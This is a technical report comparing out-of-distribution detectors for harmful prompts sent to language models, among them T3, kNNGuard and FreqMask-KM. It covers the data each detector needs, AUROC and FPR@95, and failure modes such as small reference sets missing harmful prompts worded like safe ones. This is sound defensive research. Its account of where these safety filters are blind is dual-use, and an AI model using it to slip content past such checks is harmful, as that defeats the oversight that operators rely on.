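# Comparing out-of-distribution detectors trained on different amounts of data

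## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what AUROC measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input to a machine-learning system by how much it differs from in-distribution (ID) data, the inputs the system is meant to handle. It flags the inputs with high scores. Engineers use these detectors in areas like driving and medical imaging, where a model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs can have serious consequences, and more recently to catch harmful prompts before a language model answers them.

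Researchers usually rank detectors by AUROC, a number between 0 and 1, averaged over several test collections. The ranking is hard to interpret when the detectors were fitted on very different amounts of data, as published detectors are. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used 200 safe prompts, *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used about 40,000, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors fitted on 80% of some 206,000 safe examples. Suppose one team fits a harmful-prompt detector on 100 safe prompts and another fits one on 40,000, and the first detector's average AUROC is higher or only slightly lower. Whether the first team's method is better, and whether the second team can stop collecting safe prompts, depends on what the detectors compute and what the average measures.

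### Inputs, scores and thresholds

What counts as in-distribution depends on who sets the boundary and what they base it on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign recogniser built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the engineers specified. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is within the specification, but the model may never have learned it, so it is still OOD for the model. For prompts, someone chooses a collection of ordinary safe prompts, and that collection defines what is in-distribution. A harmless question can then be OOD because it is in a language the collection lacks.

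Under the strict definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls where the ID distribution has almost none, as with photographs of cars for a dataset of animals. Harmful prompts don't necessarily meet this definition, because a harmful request can share most of its words with a safe one. Using an OOD detector to find harm therefore means assuming that harmful prompts tend to fall where ID data is rare.

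A detector gives each input x a score S(x) and flags x when S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. The score depends on the detector's design and any data its makers fitted it on. They choose the threshold separately, often using a further sample of safe inputs, and the threshold is unreliable if that sample is small.

Most current detectors work on vectors rather than raw text or pixels. A pretrained network, called an encoder, turns each input into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. (An encoder that is an image classifier is usually called a "backbone".) Many detectors also compare each new input with a stored set of examples, called the reference set. In the opening case, the two reference sets contain 40,000 and 100 examples.

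### Four kinds of detector

The difference that matters most for a comparison of data is what a detector learns from.

Some detectors read their score off a classifier that someone has already trained on labelled ID classes. The classifier produces one raw number ℓ_c per class c, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c(x) = exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

S(x) = 1 − max_c p_c(x)

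In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the maximum softmax probability the most basic baseline in the field. It relies on a classifier being confident on familiar inputs and less confident on unfamiliar ones, an assumption that can fail badly. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name surgical instruments. Its mean confidence was 79% on in-distribution images that it labelled "Grasper", but 94% on images of unfamiliar robotic instruments that it gave the same label.

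Other detectors measure a distance to the reference set and need no classes and no harmful examples. Let z be the vector of a new input, μ the mean of the reference vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how far the vectors spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

S(x) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

In effect it counts standard deviations. Suppose the safe vectors have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along another, with no correlation. A prompt two units from the mean along the wide axis scores 0.67, and a prompt two units away along the narrow axis scores 4. Ordinary straight-line distance gives both of them 2. On 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.733 from straight-line distance to the mean and 0.944 from the Mahalanobis distance, with the same vectors underneath. (For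 image classifiers the usual version computes the distance to each class mean and keeps the smallest.)

The k-nearest-neighbour distance drops the mean and keeps every reference vector:

S(x) = ‖ z − z₍ₖ₎ ‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference vector to z. Using the distance to z₍ₖ₎ helps when safe data form separate clusters. If half the safe prompts are about cooking and half are computer code, the mean lies in the empty space between the two clusters. An odd prompt that lands there is close to the mean but far from every reference vector.

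Llorente-Saguer's detector, the closest real example to the 100-prompt case, is a distance method. It takes the vectors that 200 safe prompts produce inside a language model, finds the direction along which they vary most, and measures the angle θ between that direction and a new prompt's vector. The score is the negative log-probability of θ under a bell curve fitted to the 200 safe angles. Across six variants of two very small language models, the AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary safe ones ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. These results come from one preprint by one author, and all the harmful prompts came from a single collection, so they show little more than that such small detectors exist and can reach a high AUROC.

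A guard model, such as the well-known Llama Guard, is a classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish safe texts from harmful ones. The classifier is commonly a language model, and its score is the estimated likelihood that a text is harmful. Strictly speaking, a guard model is not an OOD detector, because it detects the kinds of harm it was trained on, not unfamiliar text. But it serves the same purpose in a product, and papers on harmful-prompt detection routinely report both in the same table.

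Training with example outliers falls between these approaches. In outlier exposure, the developer shows a classifier extra inputs from outside its classes and trains it to spread its probability evenly across its classes for those inputs. In the main results of Zhang and colleagues, this method gave the best AUROC on the harder image sets for a ten-class classifier, 0.948 compared with 0.880 for the plain softmax score. The example outliers must not share categories with the test outliers, or the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. The first version of the same benchmark had such an overlap, and the second removed it.

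### AUROC by hand

Start with the threshold above every score and lower it step by step. At each step record the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of OOD inputs flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of ID inputs flagged. Plotting TPR against FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The same number is also a probability:

AUROC = ∫ TPR d(FPR) = P(S_OOD > S_ID) + ½ P(S_OOD = S_ID)

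AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counted as half. This probability equals the area under the ROC curve because the curve moves right only when the falling threshold passes an ID input, and its height at that point is the share of OOD inputs that score above that ID input. The area is the average of these heights, which is the share of OOD-ID pairs that the detector orders correctly.

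If detector A gives four ID inputs scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four OOD inputs scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, there are 16 pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The OOD input at 0.3 scores higher than two ID inputs. The one at 0.6 scores higher than three and ties with the fourth, which counts as half, so it contributes 3.5. The other two each score higher than all four. The total is 13.5, so the AUROC is 13.5 / 16 = 0.844. The area under the ROC curve, with straight lines between its points, is also 0.25 × 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.844.

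A detector that scores at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that, given one input from each group, the detector ranks them in the wrong order more often than the right one. For example, on the robotic-instrument images above, the methods that Gutbrod and colleagues categorize as based on classifier outputs averaged 0.337.

Because AUROC depends only on pairwise comparisons, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. Squaring all eight scores of detector A still gives 13.5 correct pairs. Llorente-Saguer's score equals (θ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀² plus a constant, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the safe angles. This score rises whenever |θ − μ₀| rises, so the absolute deviation alone has the same AUROC. AUROC therefore gives no information about where the scores lie, and two detectors with equal AUROC might need thresholds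 of 0.3 and 3,000.

The ratio of ID to OOD inputs does not affect AUROC either. If each of A's ID inputs appears ten times, 135 of 160 pairs count as correct, which is 0.844 again. Accuracy does change. With the threshold at 0.3, detector A flags all four OOD inputs and two of the four ID inputs, so it is right on six of eight, or 75%. With the copied inputs it is right on 24 of 44, or 55%, and only four of the 24 inputs it flags are OOD. *OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point for image recognition that overall accuracy is an average of the success rates on the two groups, weighted by their sizes, so it changes with the ratio while AUROC does not. This makes AUROC useful for comparing papers with different test sets, but it does not show how many false alarms a service would face when nearly all of its traffic is harmless.

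### Reading one point on the curve

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how well a detector performs at the one threshold used in practice. Detector B below has the same AUROC as detector A.

| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | ID inputs flagged when all OOD are caught | OOD inputs caught with no ID flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.844 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
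| Detector B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.844 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

B is better for someone who must catch everything, and A for someone who cannot tolerate a false alarm. Real gaps can be far larger. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of attacks but caught 0.2% of them at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

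The most common single-point measure is FPR@95, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is better. With only four OOD inputs, catching 95% means catching all of them, so FPR@95 is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. FPR@95 describes the end of the curve where nearly all OOD inputs are caught. For a service that blocks prompts automatically, the opposite end, where few ID inputs are flagged, may matter more. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* therefore reports the share of unsafe inputs caught when 5% of safe ones are flagged.

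Authors disagree about which class to call "positive", and the choice changes FPR@95. Yang and colleagues treated ID inputs as positive in the first OpenOOD paper, and a year later Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD. AUROC stays the same as long as the score's direction is also reversed, because "the ID input looks more familiar" and "the OOD input looks less familiar" describe the same event. With ID as positive, however, FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. On the toy data that is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, which makes B the worse detector, whereas it was the better one with OOD as positive. Gutbrod and colleagues mix the two conventions by declaring OOD positive but defining FPR@95 at the point where 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that definition would fix the false-positive rate at 5% for every method,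 but their averages run from 12% to 93%, so a reader would have to look at the code to know which quantity they report. From here on, this report treats OOD inputs, and so harmful prompts, as the positives.

### OpenOOD and the benchmark average

A benchmark for OOD detection pairs a set of ID test inputs with a set of OOD test inputs. For years, each paper on image data chose its own pairs. Yang and colleagues complained that some authors reported only the datasets on which their method did well, that papers preprocessed images differently, and that some benchmarks had scores above 99%, where further gains meant little. They built OpenOOD, which put 35 methods into one codebase with fixed test sets, and they removed images that belonged to ID classes from the OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues extended OpenOOD to larger datasets, set aside data for tuning, and repeated most training runs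 three times.

OpenOOD also sorts the OOD sets into near and far. In the original definition, near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in what they depict, while far-OOD data also differ visibly in style. For CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and bird, the near sets are other small photographs of objects, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to divide the sets by content, so they divided them by difficulty for existing detectors and labeled the harder sets near.

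The usual benchmark summary computes one AUROC per OOD set and takes their unweighted mean. In the near group for ImageNet, a set of 49,000 images and a set of 5,879 therefore count equally. Merging all the inputs and computing a single, pooled AUROC gives a different quantity. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) still uses the averaged format, reporting near, far and average figures for AUROC and FPR@95.

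An average of this kind depends on the datasets included in it. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour distance had a near-OOD average of 0.906, compared with 0.753 for ASH, a method that edits the classifier's internal activations before scoring. On ImageNet, ASH did better, with 0.782 compared with 0.711 for the nearest-neighbour distance.

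Even on one benchmark, the summary score depends on how the results are averaged. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.711 on near data and 0.902 on far data, while the softmax score got 0.760 and 0.852. Averaging the two groups gives 0.806 for both methods, although the softmax score is about five points better on near data and the nearest-neighbour distance is about five points better on far data. Averaging over the five datasets instead gives 0.825 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.815 for the softmax score, a one-point lead that comes entirely from having three far datasets and only two near ones.

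## Counting all the data each detector uses

In the opening case, the figures of 100 and 40,000 safe prompts cover only the reference sets. A detector's data budget includes the amount and kind of all the data it uses, from pretraining its encoder to choosing its threshold. A detector with a smaller reference set may use more data of another kind, which may be harder to get.

### The entries of a data budget

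A full count has seven entries.

- Encoder pretraining is the text or images from which the encoder learned. It is usually far larger than anything the detector's developers add.
- Classifier or guard-model training covers the labelled ID classes behind a softmax score, or the labelled texts behind a guard model.
- The reference set is the source of the figures 100 and 40,000.
- Labelled harmful examples may sit in the reference set or in a training set. For image detectors, the equivalent is a set of example outliers.
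- OOD data for tuning is what developers use to choose settings, such as the number of neighbours or the layer of a language model. If they keep the setting that best separates some harmful prompts from safe ones, those prompts have shaped the detector, even though they appear in none of its formulas.
- Threshold data can consist of safe prompts alone if the aim is to hold false alarms at 5%, but a threshold meant to catch 95% of harmful prompts requires labelled harmful prompts.
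- The test batch counts when a detector scores an input partly by comparing it with other inputs that arrive at the same time.

Few papers report all of these. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is unusually clear about several. Its detector is a probe, a linear classifier applied to a language model's internal vectors. The training set has 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts. In each run, the researchers fit the probe on 3,200 of these and held out the rest. They set the threshold on separate benign prompts and measured false alarms on another group. They also checked for overlaps between the groups and found eight pairs of prompts that differed only in capitals or spacing, including three pairs between the training and evaluation data.

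A detector described as "training-free" can still depend on data that should be counted. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a "training-free" safeguard that checks a reply while the language model is still writing it. The safeguard relies on an already trained guard model and on samples labelled safe and unsafe.

### How Trust The Typical works

The detector with 40,000 prompts is T3, short for Trust The Typical, by Ganguly and colleagues. It computes twelve neighbourhood measures for each prompt and scores how unusual their combination is among safe prompts.

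Three public text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn the prompt into a vector, which T3 then rescales to length 1. The squared distance between two rescaled vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so it depends only on their directions.

T3 then computes four measures per encoder. Let there be m reference prompts and a set of test prompts, one of which is y. Draw a ball around each reference prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. Draw a ball around y that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. The measures are:

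- precision(y) = 1 if y lies inside at least one reference prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise
- density(y) = (number of reference balls that contain y) / (k × m)
- recall(y) = (number of reference prompts inside y's ball) / m
- coverage(y) = 1 if at least one reference prompt lies inside y's ball, and 0 otherwise

By these definitions, precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero. The twelve numbers therefore contain no more information than the six density and recall values, although the yes-or-no values of precision and coverage may make the next step easier.

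That step is to learn which combinations are normal for safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues randomly split the reference set in half before computing the measures. Without the split, a safe prompt would count among its own neighbours and look more typical than a new prompt could. They then fit one of two models to the measures. A Gaussian mixture describes the safe data as a sum of 1 to 64 bell-shaped clusters. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the safe data, and a setting called ν controls roughly what share may fall outside. Prompts that fit the model poorly get high scores.

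This fitting uses no labelled harmful prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues leave two other uses of data unclear. They choose ν by "validation accuracy" without describing the validation prompts. It matters whether these included harmful prompts, because accuracy on safe prompts alone would tend to favour whichever boundary accepts the most. Reporting FPR@95 also requires a benchmark's labelled harmful prompts, and the paper does not explain how an operator should set a threshold for a live service.

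### What the 40,000 prompts contain

The T3 paper describes its reference set differently in the main text and the appendix. The main text lists three public collections of instructions and conversations in equal parts: Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The appendix lists four sources in equal parts, adding hh-rlhf, a collection from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the better of two replies. The appendix's list is more plausible. According to the appendix, the experiments on attacks used 40,000 prompts for fitting and 15,000 for testing. An equal three-way split of those 55,000 would take about 18,300 from Dolly, but the version of Dolly used in the paper has only about 15,000.

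Ganguly and colleagues state that the ID data contains no harmful or toxic examples. But when they used the preferred replies from hh-rlhf, the fourth source, as safe data in a separate experiment, they found extensive toxic content, including lists of profanities. No method they tried on that task did much better than chance. If the appendix is right, a quarter of the main reference set comes from hh-rlhf, though perhaps from cleaner parts of it, so the 40,000 prompts described as safe may not all have been checked.

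The figure of 40,000 also doesn't apply to all of T3's results. For the tests in other languages, the developers fitted T3 on 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant. The main text says this model was trained only on English, but OpenAssistant's conversations are in many languages, and the appendix doesn't mention filtering them. The developers used 3,500 safe prompts from the benchmark itself for a test of excessive refusals, 1,250 Dolly prompts for one family of disguised attacks, and 1,000 Alpaca prompts for measuring speed in a running system. A separate curve for smaller reference sets is relevant to how many examples a detector needs.

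### When prompts arrive one at a time

Recall and coverage make the test batch part of the data T3 uses. The size of the ball around a new prompt depends on the other test prompts, so the same prompt can get different scores in different test batches.

Suppose four reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, k = 1, and a harmful prompt arrives at 5. If another harmful prompt arrives with it at 5.5, the ball around 5 has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference prompts. Recall and coverage are both 0, so the prompt looks out-of-distribution. If it arrives instead with two safe prompts at 0.5 and 1.5, the radius is 3.5 and the ball contains the reference prompts at 2 and 3. Recall is then 0.5 and coverage is 1, so the prompt looks well covered, although neither it nor the reference set has changed. Precision and density are 0 in both cases because they use only the balls around the reference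 prompts.

For each encoder taken separately, recall and coverage provide no information about a lone harmful prompt in otherwise safe traffic. This follows from their definitions if the reference set represents the service's traffic. Safe test prompts and safe reference prompts then come from the same distribution, so the prompts closest to any point, however remote, are a random mixture of the two groups. The number of reference prompts closer than the k-th closest test prompt is therefore just as likely to be high or low for a remote point as for a central one. Ganguly and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that a safe prompt in a batch of n safe prompts has an expected recall of k/n. The same argument gives k/n for one harmful prompt among n − 1 safe ones. Recall and coverage do help when similar harmful prompts arrive together, and the benchmarks supply up to 10,000 harmful prompts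 at once.

The paper's ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method, indicates how much recall and coverage contribute. FPR@95 on four benchmarks rose from below 2% with all four measures to between 21% and 35% with only precision and density. AUROC changed much less, falling from above 0.99 to between 0.95 and 0.97. The results without recall and coverage are probably the better guide for a service in which harmful prompts are rare and unrelated.

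A difference in batch size between fitting and use can also cause errors. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, to check replies during generation. They fitted this version on 1,000 safe prompts, split into two halves of 500, and scored texts in batches of 32. If one half served as the test prompts during fitting, a typical safe prompt had a recall of k/500 then but has k/32 in a live batch, about 16 times as much. A model fitted on the smaller values could classify ordinary live prompts as unusual, unless the software corrects for the difference.

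The experiments in vLLM measured only speed, so they don't settle this. T3 slowed generation by 1.5% with 500 prompts and by 6% with 5,000. When too few texts are ready for a full batch, the system either waits or proceeds with a smaller one. The paper gives timings for batches of 8 to 64 finished replies, but it doesn't report detection results by batch size or for a single prompt. An operator could compare each new prompt with a stored set of safe prompts instead of the live batch. That would keep n fixed, but recall and coverage would still not separate harmful prompts from safe ones, because of the symmetry above.

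Ganguly and colleagues are right that T3's density models use no test data. T3 uses the test prompts later, without labels, when it computes the measures. This doesn't mean that test labels leaked into its training, but it does give T3 information that a detector scoring each prompt alone doesn't have, and a fair comparison has to account for that.

### kNNGuard and its fifty harmful examples

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses a reference set close in size to the one in the opening case. The abstract describes "a small bank of 50 safe and unsafe prompts", which could mean 50 in total. However, the recommended reference set has 100 examples, 50 safe and 50 unsafe, according to a page also titled *kNNGuard* (2026) from Mindgard, the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University.

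Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested the method independently and set out its formulas. The new prompt goes through an ordinary language model, usually after an instruction that describes what to allow. kNNGuard reads the model's internal vector for the last token (a word or part of a word) at nine layers. At each layer it finds the 13 bank examples closest to the new prompt by cosine distance, and these examples vote:

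s(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance to example i, and yᵢ is 1 if the example is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Suppose there are three neighbours instead of 13: two unsafe examples at distances of 0.2 and 0.5, and a safe one at 0.25. Their weights are 5, 2 and 4, so the score is 7/11, or 0.64.

kNNGuard then averages the nine scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the bank's safe and unsafe examples well. It measures separation by the squared distance between the two group means, divided by the spread within the groups. A small text encoder supplies a tenth score by the same voting rule. If either the layer average or the encoder's score is clearly further from 0.5 than the other, kNNGuard uses that one, and otherwise it blends them.

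kNNGuard therefore uses the labels twice, in the votes and in the layer weights. Without the 50 unsafe examples, every neighbour would vote 0 and every prompt would score 0. T3 does not depend on labels in this way, since all its fitted data has the same label. kNNGuard uses 1/400 as many reference prompts as T3, but 50 of them are labelled harmful examples, while T3 uses none.

The two methods also detect different things. kNNGuard estimates which of two known groups a prompt resembles, as a guard model does. A prompt unlike anything in the bank still gets its score from the 13 closest examples, and it passes if most of them are safe. T3 is meant to flag such a prompt for being unfamiliar. So a higher score for kNNGuard on harm that resembles its 50 examples would not show that 100 safe prompts can replace 40,000.

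The 100 examples cover only one task. Mindgard reports tests in six domains, including medical prompts, computer code and attempts to override a model's instructions. A separate bank for each domain would require 600 examples in total. Ronchetti found that even a single task may need more than one bank. Banks of short prompts gave an AUROC of 0.742 on short harmful-content prompts but 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, averaged over two language models and using only the layer scores. Adding a second bank of 100 longer examples raised the AUROC on the long prompts to 0.722 but doubled the amount of labelled data.

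Mindgard does not state what data the developers used to set the threshold, or to choose 13 neighbours and a bank of 100 prompts. The developers had more labelled data, because they also timed building a bank of 13,854 prompts. If they compared bank sizes on labelled test prompts before recommending 100, those prompts should be counted in the tuning entry. Ronchetti reused the published settings and reported AUROC, which needs no threshold.

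### Shots and percentages

In image classification, a "shot" is one labelled training image per class. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, so a "one-shot" detector uses 1,000 images and a "16-shot" detector uses 16,000. By the same convention, kNNGuard is a 50-shot method with two classes.

One-shot detectors often build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP places an image and a matching description close together in one vector space, so a developer can describe the ID classes by name, for example "a photo of a goldfish", before adding any images. Even a "zero-shot" detector uses 1,000 class names. The one image per class then adjusts a model whose pretraining data probably included most of these objects. A good one-shot result therefore shows that a user of CLIP may need few extra images, not that 1,000 images are enough to learn what ImageNet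 looks like.

Percentages can mislead in the other direction. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, from September 2026, 80% of the 206,000 safe examples is about 165,000, roughly four times the size of T3's reference set. The detectors use a language model's activations, which are its internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on safe activations, converts each vector into a longer one in which nearly all entries are zero. For some of the models tested, a vector with 4,096 entries becomes one with 16,384 entries, or features, of which about 100 are active (nonzero). The simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, groups the safe vectors into clusters and keeps only the features most often active. It then scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster centre on those features.

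This procedure uses no harmful examples, but an optional step adjusts each cluster's scores using a labelled set of up to 1% of the data. If that is 1% of the 206,000 examples, the step could use about 2,000 labelled examples, twenty times as many as in kNNGuard's entire bank. The paper reports results with and without this step, and only the results without it belong in a comparison of detectors that use no harmful examples.

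### The budgets side by side

The table gives the seven entries for each of the four detectors. "Not stated" means that the developers' account doesn't give the information. The CLIP column describes a type of detector, so some of its entries depend on which method is used.

| Budget entry | T3 | kNNGuard | One-shot CLIP on ImageNet-1k | FreqMask-KM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining | Three public text encoders | A public language model and a small text encoder | About 400 million image-caption pairs | A public language model |
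| Classifier or guard-model training | None | None | Depends on the method | None, but a sparse autoencoder fitted on safe activations |
| Reference set or equivalent | 40,000 safe prompts in the main tests, 1,000 to 30,000 in others | 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts per task | 1,000 labelled images | About 165,000 safe examples |
| Labelled harmful or outlier examples | None intended | 50 per task, within the bank | Depends on the method | None in the basic version |
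| OOD data for tuning | Not stated; validation data undescribed | Not stated | Depends on the method | Up to 1% labelled data in the calibrated version |
| Threshold data | Not stated for live use | Not stated | Depends on the method | Threshold treated as given |
| Test batch | Used by recall and coverage | Not used | Usually not used | Not used |

Users of a public encoder or guard model don't have to train it, only run it, though T3 has to run three encoders on each prompt. The pretraining of a public encoder can still include information about harm. kNNGuard and FreqMask-KM use vectors from language models, and Ronchetti's tests and those in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* used instruction-tuned models. Developers commonly train such models to refuse harmful requests, which requires examples of those requests. A detector built on one may therefore work partly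 because of labels that its own developers never collected.

A service can avoid collecting its own safe reference prompts only if a public collection resembles its traffic. A hospital or a bank would probably need to collect its own and check that they are safe. At ten seconds per prompt, a reviewer would need 17 minutes to check 100 prompts and 111 hours to check 40,000. Each harmful example takes more work, though fifty is still a modest number for one task. Someone has to find or write the examples, decide what the policy prohibits, and update the collection when new attacks appear.

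Threshold data nearly always takes the user some work to obtain, because it should come from the service's own traffic and must not overlap with the reference set. If a detector uses 100 reference prompts and a threshold based on 1,000 other safe prompts, the user has to check 1,100 prompts. Using the test batch requires no labels, but prompts may have to wait until enough others arrive.

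## How detection changes with the number of reference samples

When a reference set shrinks from 40,000 prompts to 100, how much detection worsens depends mainly on what the detector computes from the set. A hundred prompts give a usable estimate of a mean but not of a full covariance matrix. They can also leave out whole kinds of safe request, which is a problem for any detector.

### Estimating a covariance matrix

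The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, Σ has 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 distinct entries, but 100 reference prompts supply only 102,400 numbers to estimate them. The small number of prompts also limits the rank of the estimated matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. After subtracting the mean, the 100 vectors sum to zero, so the last one follows from the other 99 and the rank is at most 99. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 925 independent directions, and the matrix has no inverse.

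One workaround, the pseudo-inverse, ignores the empty directions. With 100 prompts in 1,024 dimensions, it normally gives every reference prompt the same distance from the mean, √(99²/100) = 9.9. The detector then can't distinguish a typical reference prompt from an odd one, and it misses any harmful prompt that differs from safe ones only in the ignored directions.

A better remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix S with a simple one:

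S_α = (1 − α)S + αvI

Here I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance per direction, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The resulting matrix has an inverse, but the distances now depend heavily on α. All the variation among 100 prompts lies in 99 directions, so the variance there averages 1,024v/99, or about 10.3v. With α = 0.1, the average variance becomes about 9.4v in those directions and 0.1v in each of the other 925. A step in one of the 925 directions then adds about as much to the distance as a step 9.7 times as long in a typical observed direction. If safe prompts do vary in those 925 directions, new safe prompts will look unusual. Developers can choose α by checking scores on held-out safe prompts, which requires more data.

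Having more prompts than dimensions makes the matrix invertible, but the estimate can still be poor. The squared distance of the reference prompts from their own mean averages almost exactly 1,024, however many there are. If the data follow a normal distribution, the average for new safe prompts is about 2,100 with 2,000 references, 1,141 with 10,000 and 1,051 with 40,000. The squared distances have a standard deviation of only about 45 when Σ is known exactly, so even with 10,000 references, a new safe prompt looks clearly less typical than the prompts used to estimate the matrix.

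It is important to test detectors on safe prompts from outside the reference set. Ganguly and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.944 from the Mahalanobis distance in their illustration with 10,000 safe texts, but only 0.62 to 0.73 from a Mahalanobis detector on six toxicity benchmarks. Differences in the harmful texts may explain some of the gap. But if they used the same 10,000 safe texts to estimate the covariance matrix and to test the detector, the AUROC in the illustration would be too high.

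Detectors that estimate fewer quantities avoid most of this. A detector that keeps only a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 1,024 dimensions can estimate each standard deviation from 100 prompts to within about 7%, but it ignores how the dimensions vary together. Llorente-Saguer's detector needs only one direction and the mean and spread of an angle. Ganguly and colleagues instead modified T3 to estimate more, replacing its balls around reference prompts with ellipsoids fitted to each prompt's neighbours. The ellipsoids became extremely elongated, and detection fell to nearly chance. A handful of neighbours can't determine a covariance matrix in a thousand dimensions, even when the full reference set is large.

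### How far away the nearest neighbours are

A nearest-neighbour detector has no matrix to estimate, but its reference points are further apart when there are fewer of them. Suppose safe vectors vary locally in m independent directions. This number, the intrinsic dimension, can be far smaller than 1,024. A ball of radius r around a safe input has a volume proportional to r^m, so if the density is about even, it contains a number of reference points proportional to n × r^m. Setting that number to k gives the distance to the k-th neighbour:

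r ∝ (k/n)^(1/m)

Going from 100 to 40,000 points with k fixed multiplies this distance by (1/400)^(1/m), which is 0.30 for m = 5 and 0.74 for m = 20. Halving the distance takes 32 times as many points when m = 5 and about a million times when m = 20.

The shorter distance matters most for harmful inputs that lie close to safe ones. Suppose the typical neighbour distance for a safe prompt is 1 with 100 references, and a harmful prompt lies 0.5 away from the region of safe prompts, at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the harmful prompt's distance to the references is about √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, only 12% more than for a safe prompt. With 40,000 references and m = 5, the distances become 0.30 for the safe prompt and 0.58 for the harmful one, nearly twice as far. With m = 20, they become 0.74 and 0.89, a difference of 21%. A harmful prompt 5 units from the safe region would stand out in every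 case, because even with 100 references it is about five times as far from them as a safe prompt is.

So a small reference set may be enough to detect text that looks nothing like ordinary requests, but still fail to detect harmful requests worded like safe ones. How much a larger set would help with those harmful requests depends on the intrinsic dimension, which varies with the encoder and the kind of text.

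### Safe inputs that the reference set lacks

The calculation above assumes that the reference set contains some examples of every kind of safe input. Suppose 1% of a service's traffic is computer code, and its developers pick 100 references at random. The probability that none of them is code is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none is, and the encoder places code far from the other safe prompts, the detector may flag all code.

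The problem is worse with larger values of k. If the score is the distance to the fifth-nearest reference, code looks familiar only when at least five references are code. The chance of that is about 0.3% with 100 random references. A random set of 40,000 would contain about 400 examples of code, so it would almost certainly have at least five.

The failure barely changes AUROC. If 1% of the safe test inputs score higher than every harmful input and nothing else changes, an AUROC of 0.950 falls to 0.941. A developer who plotted AUROC against the size of the reference set could see an almost flat curve and conclude that 100 prompts were enough, even though the detector was blocking every user who submitted code.

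Most services have many rare kinds of request. If 20 kinds each make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 100 requests would miss about seven of them on average, or 7% of traffic. Developers can estimate the missing share without a full list of kinds with the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample divided by the sample size. If eight kinds appear exactly once among 100 reference prompts, roughly 8% of traffic probably belongs to kinds that the set lacks.

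Choosing references by domain helps when the set is small, the main domains are known, and the encoder separates them. A developer with 20 known domains could take five prompts from each, which guarantees that every domain is represented. The common domains then get fewer references, but this has little effect on a nearest-neighbour detector. Cutting a common domain from 80 references to 40 increases its neighbour distance by 15% if m = 5 and by 4% if m = 20.

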